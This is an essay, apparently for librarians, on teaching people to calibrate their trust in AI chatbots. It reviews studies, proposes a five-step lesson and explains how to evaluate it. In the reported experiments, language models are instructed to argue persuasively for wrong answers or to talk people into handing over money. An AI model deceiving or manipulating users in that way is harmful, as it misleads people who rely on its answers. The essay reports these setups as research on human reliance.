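calibration gap = average confidence − share of answers that are right

Suppose a class looks at 100 answers from a tool that is right 70% of the time, and the class's average confidence in the answers is 90%. The class overtrusts the tool by 20 points. After the librarian gives a talk about fabrications, average confidence falls to 60%, so the class now undertrusts the tool by 10 points. Anyone who looked only at the size of the gap would think she had halved the problem.

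More people probably start out trusting AI too much than too little. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people generally overestimated how accurate language models were on multiple-choice questions, and the models' explanations did not help them judge which answers were likely to be right.

Average confidence also doesn't show what people do with individual answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A class can measure this by counting how many right answers and how many wrong ones it accepts. The table assumes that people without this judgement accept both equally often.

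| The class | Average confidence | Gap | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talk | 90% | +20 | 63 | 27 |
| After the talk | 60% | −10 | 42 | 18 |
| Perfect average, no judgement | 70% | 0 | 49 | 21 |
| Perfect average, good judgement | 70% | 0 | 63 | 7 |

The talk stops the class from using nine wrong answers but also leads it to reject 21 right ones. That is worthwhile only if using a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (21 ÷ 9). It probably does for an appeal deadline, but not for a soup recipe. People can also recover the right answers they rejected by looking them up, in which case the harm is mostly the time this takes.

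Poor judgement can be hard to notice when a tool is very accurate. Someone who accepts everything from a tool that is right 95% of the time will rarely go wrong, but will accept all of its mistakes.

Helpers can realistically teach people which kinds of answer to look up, but no lesson can teach them to recognise every mistake on sight, because even software does this badly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence signal is about as informative as those in published studies. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to discard 52% of its right answers. A person reading fluent text on a screen may have even less evidence of which answers are wrong.

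### Learning from the right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice that an AI adviser is unreliable. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

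The adviser was usually an OpenAI language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for each half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

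| Experiment | Did participants see the right answers? | Final question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One they had confidently got right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | One they had confidently got right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (AI advisers) | Yes | One they were confident about | 90% | 55% | – |

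In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after each conversation, and they relied less on an adviser that had misled them. Even so, 61% of those with the unhelpful adviser followed it on the fifth question, after seeing it get the first four wrong. The 128 students in the second experiment were not shown the right answers, and they followed the adviser about nine times in ten, however often it had been wrong. The instructions had warned them that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

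The third experiment, with 420 students, made participants harder to persuade. The final question was the one each participant had most confidently got right, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose who saw the right answers along the way. Among participants who talked with the adviser and saw those answers, 67% gave in to an adviser that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among those who talked with the adviser but didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

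The 67% is as worrying as the 48%, because a tool's good record doesn't show which of its answers will be wrong. These participants had correctly learned that their adviser was reliable, and two-thirds of them then took its advice and gave up a right answer they had been very confident about.

The fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, compared AI advisers with participants who played the same role. The AI advisers persuaded people in 83% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65%. A good record made the AI more persuasive but had little effect on how persuasive human advisers were. Participants already relied heavily on the AI in the first conversation, and lost trust in it mainly when they saw it make mistakes.

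Outside an experiment, people rarely find out so quickly whether a chatbot was right. Someone who asks about his pension may learn of a mistake a year later, or never. A librarian or teacher can check the answer with him immediately, giving him the feedback that was decisive in these experiments.

Jones and colleagues did not test whether helpers could improve people's trust in this way, so this is an inference. Participants got their feedback from the experiment's own screen, which they had little reason to doubt, and the study leaves open what other sources would work. The researchers also told the advisers to defend false answers, which chatbots aren't normally instructed to do, and gave participants no reward for being right. Since some patrons already believe chatbots over librarians, a helper should open the official page and let the learner read it, rather than just say that the chatbot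 is wrong.

People can quickly learn when to trust an AI if they get good feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's guess about which colour had the most dots and a score for how confident it was. Participants judged whether the guess was right and found out immediately. They did this 50 times, typically finishing the experiment in about nine minutes. When the AI's confidence scores were sensible, participants accepted 72% of its right answers in the first ten rounds and 90% in the last ten, while their acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%. A general fall in trust would have lowered both figures, so participants had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

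Participants even learned to correct for an overconfident AI. But when the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a probable mistake, 44% never really learned to adjust. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. It was also a much better clue than a chatbot's confident tone. People learning to judge a chatbot need another clue, and the best one available is probably the kind of task.

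### Warnings and role-play

Handing out a warning is much easier than arranging 50 rounds of practice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school one of two texts. One was a short introduction to ChatGPT, and the other added an explanation of how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's help, and half of ChatGPT's suggestions were wrong.

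Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% for those who read the shorter one, a difference that could be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%. Students therefore accepted right suggestions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones after the shorter text, and about 14 points more often after the longer one. The study was small, but the longer text seems to have produced undertrust.

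Warnings inside the tool have a similar weakness. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested adding a disclaimer to a chatbot's advice, highlighting uncertain passages and leaving the answer implicit. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the advice.

More detailed warnings about AI lowered people's trust in it for health information without making them more confident about when to use it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models and giving an example of a bad answer. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, and it fell further when the cards dealt specifically with health. Confidence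 in deciding when to use AI was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, but this difference was not significant.

The cards had some effects that a helper would want. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards narrowed this difference. The cards also made people prefer ordinary web search for medical questions, but barely changed their views on healthy-living advice. However, participants who wrote that they would "verify" important information rarely said what they would verify or how. Zhou and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge real answers, so their results can't show whether the lower trust was better calibrated.

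Role-play takes more effort from the learner. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some participants spent about 15 minutes pretending to be a language model in training. They guessed the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the better of two replies. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to an AI that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated cause or choose a particular hotel.

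Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both the role-play group and the video group. But the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role-play. For example, if half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of those who did the role-play would be.

This could help someone facing a scam, but the role-play made people harder to persuade in all three situations, including the one that benefited a charity. Among those who paid, the trained participants gave more on average to the charity and less to the AI that was only trying to get money. That might reflect better judgement or chance, and no real money changed hands. Participants also didn't have to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether role-play would help the bus driver spot a false deadline.

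Some learners need to trust AI more. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems. In 14.6% of the conversations, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the problem wrong, while in about 4% they followed incorrect advice and got it wrong. A teacher who began by lecturing these students about AI fabrications might have made them do worse.

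### A lesson in five steps

A school workshop in France is the closest test of the kind of lesson a librarian could run. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who attended the workshop with 40 who did not. In two hours, the pupils learned how language models work and fail. They then worked in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, evaluating the reply and revising the prompt.

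Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. When workshop pupils accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and averaged 11.4 out of 20 for their own answers, compared with 10.3 for the others.

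The school timetable decided which classes attended, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which is what the bus driver most needs to learn. The librarian can build on it with five steps:

1. **Predict.** Before anyone opens the chatbot, each learner reads ten questions and writes down how many it will get right.
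2. **Ask.** The class puts the questions to the chatbot one at a time. For each answer, learners write how confident they are that it is right, from 0 to 100%, and whether they would use it without checking.
3. **Check.** They look up the answer in a source that doesn't depend on the chatbot, such as the council's website or a timetable.
4. **Score.** Each learner works out the calibration gap and counts the right and wrong answers that he or she would have used.
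5. **Repeat.** They do it again with a different kind of task.

On Wednesday, the class could first ask the chatbot about local facts, such as when a bus pass becomes valid in the morning, and then have it put paragraphs from official letters into plain English. Suppose the bus driver predicts that the chatbot will get nine out of ten local facts right, and it gets seven. He would have relied on nine answers, including all three wrong ones. With the letters, he predicts six out of ten and it gets all ten right. This teaches him more than a general warning would, because he needs to be more careful with local facts and less careful with the letters.

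In an hour-long session, a librarian should probably spend no more than five or ten minutes explaining how a chatbot works. Haritz and colleagues believe that people need a reasonably accurate picture of how a system works before they can trust it appropriately, and they recommend hands-on activities to build that understanding. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, however, adding an explanation of how language models work had no significant effect on trust or on confidence in deciding when to use them. This doesn't prove Haritz and colleagues wrong, because the explanation was only a few cards, which teach much less than weeks of classroom activities could. But a librarian can't fit those weeks of activities into an hour.

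Ten questions give only a rough idea of a tool's accuracy. If the tool is right 70% of the time, there is about a 15% chance that it will get five or fewer right, and about the same chance that it will get nine or ten. A class that sees nine right answers may trust the tool too much. The librarian can reduce this problem by combining results from several classes that test the same task.

A class using a good tool might also see no mistakes. The third of Jones and colleagues' experiments suggests that a perfect record can make the next mistake more persuasive. The librarian can save a few wrong answers from earlier sessions and mix them in for practice, but she should tell the class she has done this. Otherwise, they will conclude that the chatbot is wrong much more often than it is.

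People may also need to see their own habits. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students could partly recognise when they relied on AI too much. It suggests asking them to predict their reliance and then showing them how much they relied on AI. The bus driver could guess before class how many of the AI's wrong answers he will accept, and he will probably remember the result if he guesses none and accepts three.

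At the end, each learner can write a card to keep beside the computer. The bus driver's might read "Fine for plain English. Look up dates, fees and opening hours. Ask the pharmacist about tablets." The card should also include the tool's name and the date, because the provider may change the model. If that happens, he can repeat the test with a few questions he already knows the answers to.

### Finding out whether the lesson worked

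The librarian can give learners a short test before and after the lesson, using ten right and ten wrong AI answers that she has saved and doesn't use in the lesson. Learners mark the answers they would use without checking. Each learner's score is the number of right answers they marked minus the number of wrong ones.

Suppose that before the lesson, the average learner would use nine of an AI's right answers and eight of its wrong ones, a difference of one. If they would use eight right answers and three wrong ones afterwards, the difference has grown to five and their judgement has improved. If they would use five right and four wrong, the difference is still one and they have only become warier. A survey about trust could make both results look like a success.

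Half of the answers in this test are wrong, so it can't measure how well people's confidence matches the tool's everyday accuracy. To measure that, she should use a separate set of answers that she hasn't selected for being right or wrong, and calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy as before.

She should also let learners say they would look an answer up, and count how often they say it. Someone who looks up everything will avoid every mistake, but he will soon get tired of it. Ideally, he would look up the fee for a bus pass but not the spelling of "sincerely".

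Asking people how much they have learned isn't enough. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who read the longer text were more likely to say they now knew how to use ChatGPT wisely, even though they went on to reject more of its right answers. In Clerc and colleagues' study, neither pupils' views about AI nor their ratings of their own thinking skills reliably predicted what they did. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, participants reported that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the others, but they were just as willing to follow the unhelpful one.

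Learners might improve just because they are taking the test for the second time. If more people sign up than the room can hold, the librarian can draw lots for places and ask those who will attend next month's class to take both tests now, for comparison. She should test everyone again after a few weeks, because a habit that lasts two days may fade before the bus pass rules next change.

A single class is too small to prove much. If four people accept one fewer wrong answer each, that could easily be luck. But if six classes in a row reject more wrong answers and keep using the right ones, the lesson is probably working. The teacher can match each learner's two test papers without names if learners write the same made-up word on both.

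### How trust spreads

People often begin to trust a tool because of the institution that offers it. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels vouching for an AI system made people trust it more, and certification made them less vigilant. A library's logo above a chatbot may have the same effect, even if the library chose the tool only for its privacy settings. The library can put up a notice saying, "We chose this tool because it does not keep your conversations. We have not checked its answers." A course that an AI company pays for needs similar care, because learners may assume that the library endorses everything in it.

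Learners also pick up how far to trust AI from the person helping them, and they probably notice what she does more than what is on her slides. If she tells the class to check dates and then copies one from the chatbot without checking it, she has shown them that checking is optional. She can instead think aloud as she works, saying, for example, "It's given me a fee, so I'm going to the council's page to check it."

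Helpers can pass on too little trust as well as too much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. With some forms of AI advice, the tutors were more likely than the public to answer wrongly when the AI's suggestion was correct. A librarian should therefore take her own test before giving it to others, because she may have been warning people against using a chatbot for a task it now does well.

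Learners then repeat what they have heard to people at home. The bus driver may tell his sister, "The library says ChatGPT is good," leaving out that it was good at putting letters into plain English but poor at local facts. She may believe him more readily than she would a librarian, because he knows her and has no reason to mislead her. If he shows her his card, she will also see the limits. The librarian could also end the lesson by having learners practise how they would explain it to someone at home.

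Good habits can also spread through this chain. Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Digital Literacy Interventions Build AI Know-how?* describes two studies by the Stanford Social Media Lab of materials that teach people to judge online information. The skills taught included lateral reading, which means opening other websites to see how they cover a claim. The lab recruited participants for one study through an online survey company, and for the other it offered the materials in free public workshops advertised by PEN America, a writers' organisation. Both groups improved, but the workshop participants, who were reached through trusted community groups, improved more. Jeffrey Hancock, who leads the research, called this "a huge finding".

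The comparison is weaker than that suggests, because the lab recruited the two groups separately. People who attend an evening workshop may be more eager to learn than people who answer surveys for a company. The studies also did not test lessons about AI, though the lab is now starting that work with the American Library Association and other partners. For now, the finding is a reasonable argument for holding the Wednesday lesson at a senior centre or a mosque if people there already know the person who runs it.

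A familiar teacher may not be essential, though. The lab also showed older adults 15- and 45-second YouTube ads, and these improved their digital literacy at a cost of 22 cents a person. A small library could play similar videos in the waiting area and save its staff for lessons that need someone to answer questions.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

A trusted helper can also spread a mistake widely. Suppose 100 people each look up a rule about bus passes on their own, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. About ten of them will be wrong, and the chance that more than 20 will be is less than one in 1,000. If all 100 instead learn the rule from one librarian, who also has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the average number of people who are wrong is still ten, but there is now a 10% chance that all 100 are.

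A mistake is harder to notice when everyone shares it. A librarian who wrongly teaches a class of 100 people that a chatbot can be relied on whenever it gives a link could leave them all open to the same kind of error. If only ten of them had learned the wrong rule, a friend would often correct them, but when the whole class has learned it, friends will confirm it to each other, and each confirmation will feel like evidence.

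Librarians should still teach, because they usually make fewer mistakes than beginners. If a librarian has a 2% chance of getting the rule wrong, the average number of people who get it wrong falls from ten to two. But all 100 could still be wrong together, so she should take extra care over the few facts that everyone will remember.

A colleague can check those facts before the class, but he needs a different source, because a page that misled her would probably mislead him too. Branches that share slides will also repeat any errors in them, so each branch should check the main facts itself before using the slides.

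The learners can protect each other too, if the lesson has taught them to check. If each of the 100 has only a 3% chance of looking up the rule and telling the librarian that it is wrong, the chance that at least one of them does so is still about 95%. She can make this easier by printing the source, the date and the library's phone number on the handout. When somebody rings to correct her, she should tell the next class and ask the people who came to the previous class to pass the correction on at home.
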